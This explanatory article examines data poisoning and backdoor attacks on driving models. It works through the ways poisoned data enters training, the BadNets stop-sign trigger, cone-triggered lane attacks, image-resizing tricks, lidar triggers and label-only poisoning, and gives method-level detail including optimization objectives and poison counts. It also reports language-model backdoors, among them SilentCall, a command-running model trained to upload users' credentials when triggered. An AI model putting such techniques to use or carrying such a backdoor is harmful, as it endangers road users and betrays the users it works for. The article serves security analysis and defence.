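# Poisoning the training data of self-driving cars: labeling vendors, fleet footage, federated learning and public datasets

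## How driving models are trained and what a backdoor in them is

A self-driving car depends on neural networks, programs whose behavior comes mostly from millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, rather than from rules an engineer wrote. To set the weights, training software runs recorded examples through the network, compares each output with the desired answer (the label), and adjusts the weights a little to reduce the error (the loss). So anyone who can change the examples or labels has some influence over how the car will drive. Data poisoning means altering or adding training data so that the model learns something the attacker wants.

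Poisoning can plant a backdoor, a hidden behavior in the trained model that appears only when a trigger is present. The trigger may be a maneuver, an object or a pattern, such as a sticker on a stop sign or two traffic cones in an unusual arrangement. Without the trigger, the model works normally, so ordinary testing tends to miss the backdoor. The severity of the threat depends largely on the channels through which data, labels, updates or weights from outsiders or insiders enter training.

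### From the camera to the released model

*Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025) describes what can happen at a carmaker or supplier to a frame from a car's front camera, such as one showing a stop sign at a suburban intersection. It calls the whole process a data flywheel, in which the company finds cases that the deployed model got wrong, corrects the labels, retrains, releases the new model and starts again. Tesla's version had taken in more than 9 billion miles of driving by early 2026, according to the paper. The open-source *Mcity Data Engine* (2025) follows much the same stages, so the process is not unique to companies with huge fleets.

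*A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training* (Xu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) lists several sources of driving data: a company's own instrumented cars, roadside sensors, crowdsourced vehicles, and cars in shadow mode, where a model computes what it would do while a person or another system drives. Outsiders can first alter a frame at this stage, and they need no access to any computer. Someone who sticks a Post-it note on the sign changes the image but not the label, and cannot know whether the frame will reach the next stage.

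Next, the car uploads the frame. Someone with full control of a customer's vehicle could in principle tamper with the recording first. Under federated learning, the recording stays in the car and the vehicle sends a model update to a server instead, so a compromised vehicle would alter the model without leaving any frame for a reviewer to check.

Most frames stop at selection, because a fleet records far more than a company can label. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a model called the Critic, which searches the robotaxi company's driving logs for poor or problematic driving. Xu and colleagues propose a score for each scene $s$:

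$$V(s) = w_r R(s) + w_u U(s|\theta) + w_d D(s|\mathcal{D}_{train})$$

$R$ measures how dangerous the scene is, $U$ how uncertain the current model (with weights $\theta$) is about it, and $D$ how far it is from the existing training data. The three $w$ terms set their relative importance. An outsider cannot set the score directly but can influence it. An odd object beside the road raises $D$ and perhaps $U$, so a selector of this kind may well pick one frame with a trigger over a thousand plain ones.

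To label a selected frame, human annotators draw a box around the sign and pick "stop sign" from a menu, or an offline model produces an auto-label and people check some of the output. Developers commonly hire outside firms for this work, and *Physical Backdoor Attacks to Lane Detection Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Han, Yang and colleagues, 2022) assumes that the attacker is a malicious data or annotation vendor. Unlike the person with the Post-it note, a vendor can change the label itself. Whether auto-labels can be trusted depends on who supplied and corrected the labeling model. In the loop that *DriveFoundry* (2026) describes, verified human corrections improve both the annotation model and the driving model's data, so a false correction that passed verification would affect both.

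During training, the team may mix the stop-sign frame with images from public datasets. It may also start from a backbone, the pretrained part of a network that turns images into features for later tasks. Whoever published those datasets or that backbone influenced the model before the stop-sign frame arrived. At Waymo, the frame may also influence the car's model indirectly. The company trains large "teacher" models, then trains smaller "student" models to reproduce what the teachers do, because only the students can run on a vehicle in real time.

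Then the team tests the model on frames held back from training. Abbaspour and colleagues stress that these must be independent of the training frames, because the score will be too high if consecutive frames of one video end up in both sets. They are concerned with accidental leakage. This independence protects less against an attacker, since the test frames usually came through the same selectors and annotators as the training frames.

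Before release, Waymo runs the candidate model in simulation and then through its safety framework. Tesla evaluates the retrained network, runs unit tests (fixed checks for particular failures) and redeploys it in shadow mode, according to *Expanding the Classical V-Model for the Development of Complex Systems Incorporating AI* (2025). Waymo's cars also carry a separate layer that checks every planned path against physical limits and traffic laws, which Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) calls a "hard backstop". Such a layer could plausibly stop a backdoor that steers toward a visible truck. A misread stop sign would be harder to catch, unless the layer gets information about the sign from another source, such as a map. After release, the cars record the next round of frames.

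### What counts as a label

*Testing autonomous vehicles and AI* (Fernández Llorca, Hamon and colleagues, 2024) divides a driving system into layers. Perception detects what surrounds the car and predicts where it will go, planning chooses a path, and control works the steering and brakes. The training data an attacker would have to falsify depends on the task.

In lane detection, the label is a list of lane boundaries, each a set of points along the line. A false label therefore has wrong points rather than a wrong class, such as points for a boundary that bends left where the road goes right.

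For 2D object detection, the label gives a rectangle around each object in the image and the object's class. For 3D detection, the rectangle is replaced by a box in space with a position, size and heading. *ODPure* (2026) distinguishes three results an attacker can aim for in a detector: misclassification (right box, wrong class), disappearance (no box around an object) and generation (a box where there is no object).

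Trajectory prediction takes the recent motion of nearby road users as input, and the label is where they went over the next few seconds. That label comes from the recording rather than from an annotator, so an attacker must edit the recorded tracks or get somebody to drive in a certain way, which is how a maneuver can become a trigger.

An end-to-end model maps sensor data to a driving path in one network. It often learns by imitation, with the expert driver's actions as the labels. *WOD-E2E* (2025), a public Waymo dataset of 4,021 driving segments, pairs eight camera views, the route and the car's own motion with the logged trajectory, and adds human raters' preferences between trajectories. A reviewer would struggle to call a path a false label, because two careful drivers may pass the same parked van differently.

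### Backdoors compared with other failures

The US standards institute NIST (2025) classifies attacks by when they happen and what they damage. In an evasion attack, the attacker leaves the training alone and finds an input that the finished model handles badly. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026) describes one in which researchers used a round mirror to reflect sunlight onto a 30 km/h sign, and the classifier read it as 80. In a backdoor attack, the attacker first chooses a trigger, then has the model trained to make a mistake when the trigger appears.

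NIST notes that backdoor attacks are the only attacks in the literature that require control of both the training data and the inputs at test time, because someone must also put the trigger in front of the camera. Controlling the inputs matters less when the trigger can appear on the road without the attacker's help. *BadDreamer* (2026), for example, uses a delivery rider in a yellow helmet as its trigger.

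Availability poisoning degrades a model's overall performance. NIST observes that standard performance metrics usually reveal it because the damage is large. A backdoor leaves those metrics close to normal.

Any large dataset contains ordinary labeling errors. A tired annotator occasionally labels a stop sign as a speed-limit sign, but these mistakes follow no pattern, and the many correct labels mostly outweigh them. A poisoner makes the same mistake whenever the sticker appears and never otherwise. Some poisoned frames even carry labels that look correct to a reviewer. A model can also learn a consistent error without an attacker, for example from an auto-labeler that always misses one type of trailer. NIST cites a result by Khaddaj and colleagues that, without further assumptions about the attack, backdoors are indistinguishable from features that occur naturally in the data.

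### The stop sign and the Post-it note

NIST credits the first backdoor poisoning attack to Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*. They pasted a yellow square the size of a Post-it note onto copies of stop-sign images from a dataset of 8,612 images, labeled the copies as speed-limit signs, and trained a detector for US traffic signs on the originals and copies together. The detector averaged 89.3% accuracy on clean signs, compared with 90.0% for one trained without the altered copies, but it classified 90.3% of stop signs with the yellow square as speed-limit signs. When they stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, the detector labeled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

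The averages don't show that accuracy on speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 82.9%, and to 76.3% in a version that used a picture of a bomb as the trigger. A team that checked each class separately would have had a reason to investigate. The attacker in this experiment was an outside contractor who ran the entire training and could change any setting, which is much more control than a labeling vendor has.

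### Why training picks up the association

Every poisoned frame shows a stop sign labeled "speed limit", so the loss rises when the network outputs "stop" for that frame. The sign's shape, color and lettering cannot help the network lower this loss, because many clean frames with the same features are labeled "stop". The only distinguishing feature is the yellow square, which appears on every poisoned sign and on no clean one. Weights that respond to the square therefore lower the loss on poisoned frames while adding almost no loss on clean ones.

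For a linear classifier the argument is exact. Such a model computes a score $f^\top x$, a weighted sum of the pixel values $x$. Take a direction $u$ of length 1 that clean images never use, for instance a corner pixel that is always black, so that $u^\top x = 0$. A clean model has no reason to put weight on it, so $f^\top u = 0$ as well. Now let poisoning add a component $c\,u$ to the weights, and let the attacker add a trigger of strength $\alpha$ to an image:

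$$(f + c\,u)^\top x = f^\top x, \qquad (f + c\,u)^\top (x + \alpha u) = f^\top x + \alpha c$$

The poisoning leaves the scores of clean images unchanged but shifts the score of a triggered image by $\alpha c$, so a large enough $\alpha$ determines the model's output. *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues, 2025) proves that a single poisoned example can be enough to plant a backdoor, and that a linear model poisoned in an unused direction behaves identically to the clean one on clean data. The paper does not study whether a data filter would detect the example.

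Road scenes are messier. Yellow things are everywhere, so a network needs a detector for this particular square in this particular place, and deep networks are good at building detectors. Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, work this out for a single neuron that can learn one feature of its own:

$$f(x) = w^\top x + \tfrac{\beta}{2}(u^\top x)^2 + c$$

Here $u$ is the direction the neuron responds to, $\beta$ is how strongly it responds, and $c$ is now a constant. Training on clean data leaves $\beta$ at zero, but poison makes it nonzero and pulls $u$ toward the trigger. Under ordinary gradient descent, $u$ reached 60% to 95% of the greatest possible overlap with the trigger. The change in clean accuracy grows only with the square of the poisoned fraction, so at 1% poison it is on the order of one part in ten thousand, times a constant that depends on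 the data. The same mechanism lets an attacker with fewer poisoned examples use a fainter trigger than a linear model would need. Their experiments used small benchmark images, so the constants may differ for video from a car. Gu and colleagues did see something similar in their sign detector, though, where groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer became active only when the sticker was there.

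The association is usually easy to learn, too. In all nine attacks tested in *Anti-Backdoor Learning* (2021), the loss fell much faster on poisoned examples than on clean ones during the first few passes through the data. In six of them, the poisoned loss was almost zero after two passes. *BackdoorBench* (2024) reports the same pattern in most cases, but with BadNets-style patches the poisoned loss sometimes fell more slowly, and the backdoor still ended up strong.

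A clean test set doesn't reveal the backdoor because it contains no signs with stickers. If the data is split at random, a few poisoned frames may end up in the test set, but they keep their false labels, so the backdoored model's wrong answers on them count as correct.

### Clean accuracy and attack success rate

Researchers measure a backdoor by clean accuracy and attack success rate. Clean accuracy is the share of trigger-free test cases the model gets right, and attack success rate is the share of triggered test cases in which the model does what the attacker wanted.

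Suppose a test uses 2,000 clean sign images. A model without a backdoor gets 1,880 right (94.0%) and a backdoored one gets 1,872 (93.6%). Two training runs of the same model could easily differ by that much. The testers then paste the sticker onto 200 other stop signs. The backdoored model classifies 184 of them as speed-limit signs, an attack success rate of 92%, while the clean model does so for 4, or 2%. Any report of an attack should include the clean model's rate, because a sticker can confuse a model that has no backdoor. In one of Gu and colleagues' comparisons, stickers cut the clean detector's average accuracy from 90.0% to 82.0%.

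*CIS-BA* (2025) adds a false trigger rate, the share of cases in which the attack fires without the trigger. This rate matters for the yellow-helmet backdoor in *BadDreamer*, which poisons a world model, a network that predicts how a scene will unfold, so that the rider vanishes from the predicted future and the car drives on. The attack succeeded end to end in 86.2% of cases with the intended rider, but it also fired in 24.6% of cases with a rider in blue and 31.4% with a yellow bicycle. If ordinary riders set it off that often, test drives would probably expose it, even though the average error on clean scenes stayed comparable.

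Success rates from different tasks are hard to compare. In *DETOUR* (2026), a targeted misclassification succeeds if the detector assigns the attacker's class to at least one box in the image, while a targeted disappearance succeeds only if the detector misses every object of the chosen class. *BadDet+* (2026) points out that a detector can output two boxes for one object, "stop sign" and "speed limit", and that the usual metric counts this as a successful attack even though the true sign is still in the output.

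A lane detector's errors can't be counted as wrong classes, so Han and colleagues measure the angle between the true direction of travel and the predicted one. For one of their backdoored detectors, the angle averaged 0.8 degrees on clean images and 23.1 degrees on images with the trigger. A car heading 23.1 degrees off course would move about four meters sideways, roughly the width of a lane, for every ten meters it traveled.

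## What the attacker can change: images, labels, updates or weights

Someone at the roadside can alter different parts of a training example than a labeling firm can. An attack that suits one can be useless to the other, so a published success rate means little unless readers know what access the attack assumed.

### Four kinds of control

| The attacker controls | Channels that grant it | What stays out of reach |
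|---|---|---|
| Images only | Objects placed beside the road; a compromised fleet car; a seller of unlabeled footage | Labels that annotators add later |
| Labels only | An annotation firm, if the developer trains on its own copy of the images; the supplier of a labeling model | The recordings |
| Images and labels | The publisher of a labeled public dataset; a vendor that sells labeled footage | The training run |
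| The model itself | A vehicle in federated learning (updates); the publisher of a pretrained backbone (weights); an outside firm that runs the training | Whatever training or averaging the developer does afterward |

"Images" here includes other sensor recordings, such as the point clouds from lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses.

What an attacker can change depends partly on the task and on the labeling contract. In trajectory prediction and imitation learning, the labels come from the recording, so the owner of a fleet car can influence them just by driving. If an annotation firm returns complete files, including the images, and nobody compares them with the originals, the firm controls both images and labels. Gupta and Passerone also list interception during data collection, which would let an attacker alter recordings in transit without being a supplier.

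An attacker's access to labels largely determines what kind of poisoning is possible. In dirty-label poisoning, the altered frame has the wrong label, as when Gu and colleagues labeled stop signs as speed-limit signs. In clean-label poisoning, the label looks correct to a reviewer, so an attacker who controls only the images can attempt it. According to the survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025), clean-label attacks typically need more elaborate optimization, and either inside knowledge of the victim's model or data for building a substitute.

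### Wrong lane lines beside two traffic cones

In 2022, Han and colleagues built one attack of each kind against lane detectors and described the pair as the first physical backdoor attacks on such systems. Both are triggered by two traffic cones close together in the adjacent lane near the boundary, one upright and one on its side. Cones are so ordinary that nobody would remove the frames containing them. This arrangement is rare, though, and the researchers did not find it in common traffic datasets, so it shouldn't set off the backdoor by accident.

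For the dirty-label attack, which they call poison-annotation, they took frames from TuSimple, a public lane dataset with 3,626 training images. They pasted the cones into each frame at a size that suited the camera, then redrew one lane boundary to lead across the real line into the next lane. They left the other boundaries correct. They poisoned between 20 and 100 frames (0.6% to 2.8% of the set) and trained four detectors that find lanes in different ways, because a vendor would not know which design the customer uses.

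On 50 test images with the cones, the four poisoned detectors were off by 18.5 to 25.7 degrees on average. Detectors trained on clean data were off by at most 3.1 degrees on the same images, so the cones alone do not explain the error. On images without cones, poisoning changed the average angle by about a tenth of a degree. Even 20 poisoned frames produced errors of 15.8 to 24.6 degrees.

The paper's introduction also gives a success rate of about 96% with less than 3% of the data poisoned. Later work often needs a single number like that, but this one is hard to connect to the results, which are reported as angles. The appendix computes a conventional success rate from how many points on each boundary the detector gets wrong, and calls it "very low". Han and colleagues explain that this measure covers every boundary in the image, while the attack moves only the lines of the car's own lane.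 That is a fair objection to the measure, but the paper still doesn't state how the 96% was calculated, so the angles are better evidence.

This attack needs control of both images and labels. A vendor selling labeled footage would have that control, but a firm that only returns lane coordinates would not. That firm would have to find frames that already contain the cones, and there may be none, because the cones make a good trigger only if they are rare.

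### Frames that change when the software shrinks them

Han and colleagues accept that a person who looked at the redrawn boundaries could spot them. Their clean-annotation attack avoids this problem by exploiting how frames are resized. Cameras record more pixels than most networks accept, so the training software shrinks each frame first. One of the four detectors takes images of 320 by 180 pixels, so a frame of 1280 by 720 has sixteen pixels for every one that reaches the network. Common shrinking functions give some of the sixteen much more weight than others. An attacker who changes mainly the heavily weighted pixels can make a frame that shows one scene at full size and another when shrunk.

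Suppose $s_0$ is an ordinary frame of a road bending right. The attacker picks a different frame, of a road bending left, and adds the cones to get $s_1^t$. Then the attacker searches for an altered frame $s_0^*$ that minimizes

$$\|s_0^* - s_0\|_2 + \|\mathrm{scale}(s_0^*) - s_1^t\|_2$$

The first term keeps the full-size frame close to the harmless image of the right-hand bend, and the second makes the shrunken version close to the image of the left-hand bend with cones. An honest annotator who opens the file sees a right-hand bend without cones and labels it correctly. During training, the network receives the shrunken version, which shows a left-hand bend with cones but is labeled as a right-hand bend.

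The frame therefore looks clean-label to a reviewer but is dirty-label once it is shrunk for the network. The attack works as well as the cruder one because training teaches the network to respond to the cones, just as it taught Gu and colleagues' detector to respond to the yellow square. The attacker needs to change only the images, but each must be made for the function that will shrink it. Of 21 open-source lane detectors that Han and colleagues checked, 20 used one of two functions, bilinear or bicubic, from one of two software libraries. An attacker who doesn't know which is in use could include frames made for each, since Han and colleagues expect a mismatched frame to have no effect.

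The resulting errors averaged 21 to 35 degrees, depending on the detector and the direction of the bend. Han and colleagues say that shrinking and training usually run as one pipeline, so annotators see only the raw files. But a developer who knows about the attack can save some of the shrunken frames and inspect them. Han and colleagues also suggest that random cropping before shrinking might spoil the hidden image, but they did not test this.

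They then tested the backdoored detectors outdoors on two vehicles, a Baidu Apollo development car and a small unmanned ground vehicle made by Weston Robot, in a parking area and on an ordinary road. With real cones in place, the ground vehicle identified a right turn as a left turn, steered left and hit the trees beside the road. The evidence is example images and videos, with no success rate over repeated drives. It shows that the backdoor can carry over from pasted cones to real ones, which is more than has been shown for most attacks on driving models.

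### Poison with correct labels

The resizing trick depends on one preprocessing step. Without it, a clean-label attack is harder, because the network can learn to classify correctly labeled frames without using the trigger. If someone puts a sticker on stop signs and the label still reads "stop", the network can predict that label from the sign's shape and color. *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tested this on an image classifier by adding a trigger only to images of the class that the attacker wanted the network to predict. Even at 25% poisoning, the attack exceeded 50% success for just one class. The paper then made the poisoned images harder to recognize, so that the network had to rely on the trigger. An attacker would accept this extra work because mislabeled images are easier to detect. When the paper tested ordinary dirty-label poison, a simple screening method turned up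 about 20 mislabeled images among the 300 inspected.

An attacker can also exploit the way object detectors learn from image regions that have no bounding box, which count as background. *Attacking by Aligning* (2023) makes a detector associate the trigger with background, so that it misses an object when someone puts the trigger on it.

In *MIRAGE*, Parsons and Li (2026) take a third approach, attacking detectors that find objects in lidar point clouds. Without using the victim's model, they design a trigger that already resembles evidence for a car. The trigger starts as 250 points scattered at random inside a ball two meters across. They add the ball to recorded scenes and run the scenes through a surrogate, their own detector trained to find only cars. Then they move the points step by step until the surrogate confidently detects a car at the ball's position.

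Next they put the ball on a car in 16 of 3,260 training frames, a poison rate of 0.5%, and leave every label unchanged. The labels are still correct, because the object labeled "car" is a car. A detector called PointPillars, trained on these frames, learns to treat the ball as another sign of a car. A pedestrian returns few laser points, so if an attacker puts a ball of 1,000 points on one (the attack makes four copies of each optimized point), the evidence for a car can outweigh the evidence for a person. PointPillars is especially vulnerable because it compresses each vertical column into one cell of an overhead map, where a dense cluster of points stands out whatever its vertical shape.

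In the test, the pedestrian detection vanished and a car appeared nearby in 63% of cases. For cyclists the rate was 83%. Parsons and Li report the average of the two, 73%. They used a generous standard, counting any car detection within three meters of the ball with a confidence score of at least 0.1.

It is unclear how much of this effect comes from the poison. When Parsons and Li trained and tested with a ball of randomly placed points instead, the rate was 42% rather than 73%, so optimizing the ball matters, but the original pedestrian or cyclist detection vanished every time. They do not report how often a detector trained on clean data mistakes a pedestrian with the optimized ball for a car. Because they optimized the ball to look like a car to a detector without a backdoor, this could happen often, and part of the 73% would then be an evasion attack. Their tests of different settings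 also suggest this, since total disruption changed much less with the poison rate than the share of car detections did. Han and colleagues did test their cones on a detector trained on clean data, which makes their claim stronger.

The attack transfers less well to other detectors. Against SECOND, which preserves more of the vertical structure, it used a 10% poison rate, a larger ball and looser criteria, and reached 47.5%. The random ball reached 56.5% there, although its car detections were mostly low-confidence. Accuracy on clean scenes also fell by 6.1 points on PointPillars, which a tester would notice. Parsons and Li attribute the drop to the extra round of training, because the random-ball model lost 7.7 points, but both models had trained on poisoned data, so the comparison doesn't rule out the poison as the cause.

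Nobody has built the trigger. Parsons and Li added its points to recorded scans with software, and they propose a physical version made of chrome spheres on thin dark struts, which a pedestrian might wear or a cyclist might carry on a rear rack. The version they illustrate is about 0.4 meters across and designed to make a cyclist disappear. In their sweep, turning pedestrians and cyclists into cars worked poorly until the trigger was about two meters across, which would be hard to wear unnoticed. The scans were also labeled before the trigger was added. An annotator who saw a two-meter cluster of mirrors attached to a parked car might draw a larger box or label the cluster as a separate object, so the poisoned data would differ from the data used in the experiment.

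### Is control over labels realistic?

Parsons and Li present Mirage as the more realistic threat partly because they consider label editing implausible. They argue that crowdsourced and third-party labels go through reviews designed to catch labels that don't match the scene, and that companies that label their own data control the process tightly, leaving an adversary no natural way in. Han and colleagues take the opposite view, that developers commonly use outside annotation services and a malicious one could "easily" poison the data.

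The evidence better supports Han and colleagues' view of outsourcing. For *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development*, Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 experts at six companies and four research institutes in Europe and the UK. They describe a supply chain in which labels routinely pass between companies, and carmakers and two tiers of suppliers each use their own annotation tools and quality controls.

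It is less clear whether review would catch a false label. Saeeda and colleagues list "limited review and logging" among 18 recurring problems, along with wrong class labels. A quality expert at an annotation supplier told them that the process lacks a feedback loop, so teams repeat their mistakes. These accounts describe honest errors and include no rates, but they suggest that review doesn't reliably flag inconsistency.

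Label error rates are best studied in KITTI, the public driving dataset on which Parsons and Li ran Mirage. *From Label Error Detection to Correction* (2025) identified 384 pedestrian label errors in 1,497 of its training images. *From Model Uncertainty to Human Attention* (2026) describes a manual recheck of 97 validation images with 566 boxes, in which the checkers added 430 missing boxes, removed 41 and adjusted 494. As *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) cautions, there is no single definition of a label error, and the counts for KITTI depend on choices such as the minimum object size. KITTI is an academic dataset from 2012, and a carmaker's review may well be stricter.

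The type of error matters more to an attacker than the total number. Of the 430 boxes added in the recheck, 425 were for cars, mostly distant ones or ones largely hidden or cut off by the edge of the image. A poisoner who deleted such boxes would be hard to tell from a careless annotator. A lane line that runs into oncoming traffic or a missing box around a cyclist ten meters ahead would look more suspicious. Han and colleagues concede that their poison-annotation attack works only if the developer doesn't inspect the training samples by hand, for instance because there are too many.

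The argument about in-house labeling holds for outside attackers, but not for an employee with access to the labeling tool. Some in-house labels also come from models rather than people.

Mirage also gives two conflicting descriptions of its attacker. In the threat model, the attacker inserts finished samples into the training set, for example by compromising the distribution of a third-party dataset. That attacker could probably change the labels too, and leaves them alone only to avoid notice. In the paper's conclusion, the attacker cannot submit samples and can only place an object where a data-collection car will pass. This second attacker has no access to labels but also cannot choose which frames to poison, whereas the 16 poisoned frames in the experiment were chosen.

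A vendor who can change labels but not images can still plant a backdoor. *CIS-BA* assumes a customer who outsources only the annotation and audits the images. Its trigger is a person under an open umbrella, a spatial relation between two objects already in the dataset. The attacker searches the existing bounding boxes for pairs in which the top and both sides of the person's box fall within the span of the umbrella's box, then relabels the person as a stop sign or deletes the person's box. Of 118,287 everyday photographs, 1,779 contained such a pair. In videos the researchers filmed, the resulting detectors made the intended mistake in more than 95% of frames on average.

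The trigger must be common in the training data. Below a poison rate of about 0.9%, or roughly 1,060 images in that collection, the attack became unreliable and the attacker would have to pick another relation. But a scene common enough to supply a thousand training images will also turn up in road tests. A failure to detect people with umbrellas, for example, would be obvious the first time the car was driven in rain.

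Jha, Hayase and Oh (2023), in *Label Poisoning is All You Need*, avoid that problem with a trigger that appears in none of the training images. They first train a backdoored model of their own in the ordinary way, with altered images, and save its weights along the way. Then they look for labels on the clean images that would move a model along the same path. If $\theta_k$ are the saved weights at step $k$, $\theta_{k+1}$ the weights after a step on the altered images, and $\phi_{k+1}$ the weights after a step on clean images with the new labels, they minimize

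$$\frac{\|\theta_{k+1} - \phi_{k+1}\|^2}{\|\theta_{k+1} - \theta_k\|^2}$$

and finally change only the labels that the search most strongly favors changing. With 1,000 of the 50,000 labels in CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures of animals and vehicles, the trigger worked 99.4% of the time and clean accuracy fell by 1.8 points. Each changed label is plainly wrong, but no trigger connects them, so a reviewer who found a few would have little reason to suspect more than sloppy work. The experiments cover image classifiers, and nobody has shown the same for a driving detector, whose labels are boxes or lines rather than one word per picture.

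It is therefore realistic to assume that an annotation firm could control labels, and "implausible" is too strong. "Easily" is also too strong, because none of these papers tested its poisoned data against a working review process at a carmaker or supplier. How many false labels would survive such a review is unknown.

### When the trigger is already in the data

The umbrella attack changes no pixels, but it is clearly data poisoning because the labels are false. The attack in *Adversarial Backdoor Attack by Naturalistic Data Poisoning on Trajectory Prediction* (Pourkeshavarz, Sabokrou and Rasouli, 2023) is harder to classify. The paper's first version, released in June 2023, called the attack IMPOSITION and described it as needing no "direct poisoning" of the training data, since its trigger was a realistic scenario taken from that data. If that were literally true, the attacker would be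 exploiting a weakness the model already had rather than planting one, and the attack would be evasion.

The method doesn't match the description. In the first version, the attacker adds vehicle trajectories to scenes and passes on the contaminated data, with a poison budget of 5%. The revised version, which has "data poisoning" in its title, is clearer about what changes. The attacker slightly alters the past track of the vehicle nearest the self-driving car, keeping it to one a real car could drive, and uses this track as the trigger. The attacker also chooses a false future path for the vehicle, such as a turn toward the self-driving car.

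A reviewer might notice a vehicle that leaves its lane for no reason, so the trigger track never appears openly in the training set. Instead, the attacker bends the lanes on the map and moves the vehicles' tracks to match, so that every vehicle appears to follow the road. An optimizer chooses the bends so that training on the disguised scene moves the weights in nearly the same direction as training on the openly false scene would. Jha and colleagues do something similar with labels.

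The attacker alters the map, the past tracks and the future tracks, and the future tracks are the labels. In the terms of the table above, the attacker controls both recordings and labels and uses that control to make clean-label poison. Argoverse, one of the two public datasets in the experiments, has about 206,000 training sequences, so 5% is roughly 10,300 poisoned sequences. Against the most accurate prediction model tested on Argoverse, the attack succeeded in 91% of cases. An attack counted as successful if the average error was more than a meter larger than a clean model's, whether or not the predicted path went where the attacker wanted.

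An attack is data poisoning if the attacker causes a change in the training set, wherever the trigger came from. For example, a driver could repeatedly swerve and then brake hard in front of fleet cars until a prediction model learned to expect braking after that kind of swerve. This would be data poisoning even though every recording was genuine and every label accurate.

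## How many poisoned frames a backdoor needs

Researchers measure the amount of poisoned data in two ways. The poison count is the number of poisoned examples, and the poison rate is their share of the training set. The two rise and fall together in experiments on a single dataset, but the difference matters to a carmaker with a much larger training set. For example, an attack that works with 36 poisoned images out of 3,626 has a poison rate of about 1%. In a training set of 50 million frames, the same attack would need about 500,000 poisoned frames if success depends on the rate, but still only 36 if it depends on the count.

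### Evidence from captions and language models

To tell whether the number of poisoned examples or their share of the dataset matters, researchers have to keep the number fixed and change the amount of clean data. Carlini and Terzis (2021) did this in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, using a model that learns from captioned pictures on the web. Training gives each picture and caption a list of numbers, called an embedding, and moves the embeddings of matching pairs closer together. The researchers put a small checkerboard patch on various pictures and paired them with captions about one chosen thing. In a dataset of 3 million pictures, 300 poisoned ones (0.01%) were enough for the model to classify patched pictures as the chosen thing about half the time.

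They then reduced the amount of clean data. With 300 poisoned pictures, the backdoor was about equally strong in datasets of 50,000 and 3 million pictures, although the poison rate was 0.6% in the smaller dataset and 0.01% in the larger. With 75 poisoned pictures, it was as strong as with 300 in datasets of up to a million, but weaker in those of two and three million. Dilution therefore seems to matter only when the number of poisoned pictures is close to some minimum.

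"Equally strong" here refers to how much more similar the model's embeddings of two pictures become when both carry the patch. Carlini and Terzis used this measure for the comparison because measuring success rates had already taken almost 10,000 hours of GPU time. Two ordinary pictures had a similarity of about 0.1, and two patched ones 0.78 in a model with 0.01% poison. The more similar two embeddings are, the more likely the model is to put both pictures in the same class, so the measure is a reasonable substitute for success rate.

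Some arithmetic suggests why clean data might matter so little. Suppose $p$ of $N$ examples are poisoned, and training goes through the whole dataset $E$ times in batches of $b$ examples. That takes $EN/b$ steps, and an average batch holds $bp/N$ poisoned examples, so the number of times the network trains on poison is

$$\frac{EN}{b} \times \frac{bp}{N} = Ep$$

The dataset size cancels out. Extra clean frames put more steps between the poisoned ones, but if they don't contain the trigger, they do little to make the network unlearn it. The size doesn't cancel if the developer trains for a fixed number of steps $T$ however much data there is. The network then trains on poisoned frames $Tbp/N$ times, and doubling the clean data halves that number. A company with more footage than it can train on could train this way.

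*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar test on language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (adjustable weights). Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, a trigger phrase and then gibberish. At every model size, 250 documents were enough to make the model produce gibberish after the trigger, and 100 were not. For the largest model, 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training text.

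The largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but larger models also learn from fewer examples, which could have offset the dilution. To test this, Souly and colleagues trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the usual amount of text, and the backdoor was about as effective. That is only a fourfold range. Carlini and Terzis varied the dataset size sixtyfold, so their experiment is better evidence that dilution itself matters little.

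The minimum number of poisoned examples differs between tasks. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a language model that runs commands on a user's computer. When the system date was in 2026, the backdoored model added a command that uploaded the user's credentials. Over 161 training runs, they varied the number of poisoned conversations from 25 to 3,181 and the number of clean ones from 795 to 3,181. They counted the backdoor as installed if it worked at least 90% of the time. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned conversations met that standard, even when poison made up 49% of the data, but runs with about 1,000 or more commonly did.

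If the rate decided success, 49% should have been more than enough. *SilentCall* also makes the converse claim that a larger clean dataset gives no protection, but this has less support because the amount of clean data varied only fourfold. Chance also affected the results near the boundary. For one combination of poisoned and clean data, four runs with different random seeds had success rates between 23% and 99.7%, although their training losses were almost identical. A developer who trains a model once and finds no backdoor can't assume that another training run on the same data won't produce one.

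Other experiments fit either explanation, the poison rate or a minimum number of poisoned examples, equally well because they varied the amount of poison and not the amount of clean data. In *Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models* (2026), three attacks on a model that answers questions about pictures failed completely at a poison rate of 0.1%. In *BackdoorVLM* (2025), image triggers that did poorly at 1% succeeded at about 5%.

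Theory doesn't settle the question either. In the earlier proofs about backdoors that Peinemann and colleagues review, some guarantees weaken as the dataset grows if the number of poisoned examples is small and fixed. Others need only a fixed number, but it can be enormous. For a linear classifier with $d$ inputs, one result requires at least on the order of $(d+1)/\varepsilon$ poisoned examples, where $\varepsilon$ is the tolerated error on triggered inputs. A color frame of 1280 by 720 pixels has about 2.8 million inputs, so this guarantee would require millions of poisoned frames, far more than experiments have needed.

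### A patch of mud that fits the scene

Liao, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Stealthy and Effective Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection*, designed an attack whose trigger looks natural in the image. An image generator paints a patch of mud or a traffic cone onto the road, with two penalties that discourage it from distorting the lane markings and the surroundings. To choose the spot, the attacker uses a detector of the same design as the victim's and computes how sensitive its loss $L$ is to each pixel:

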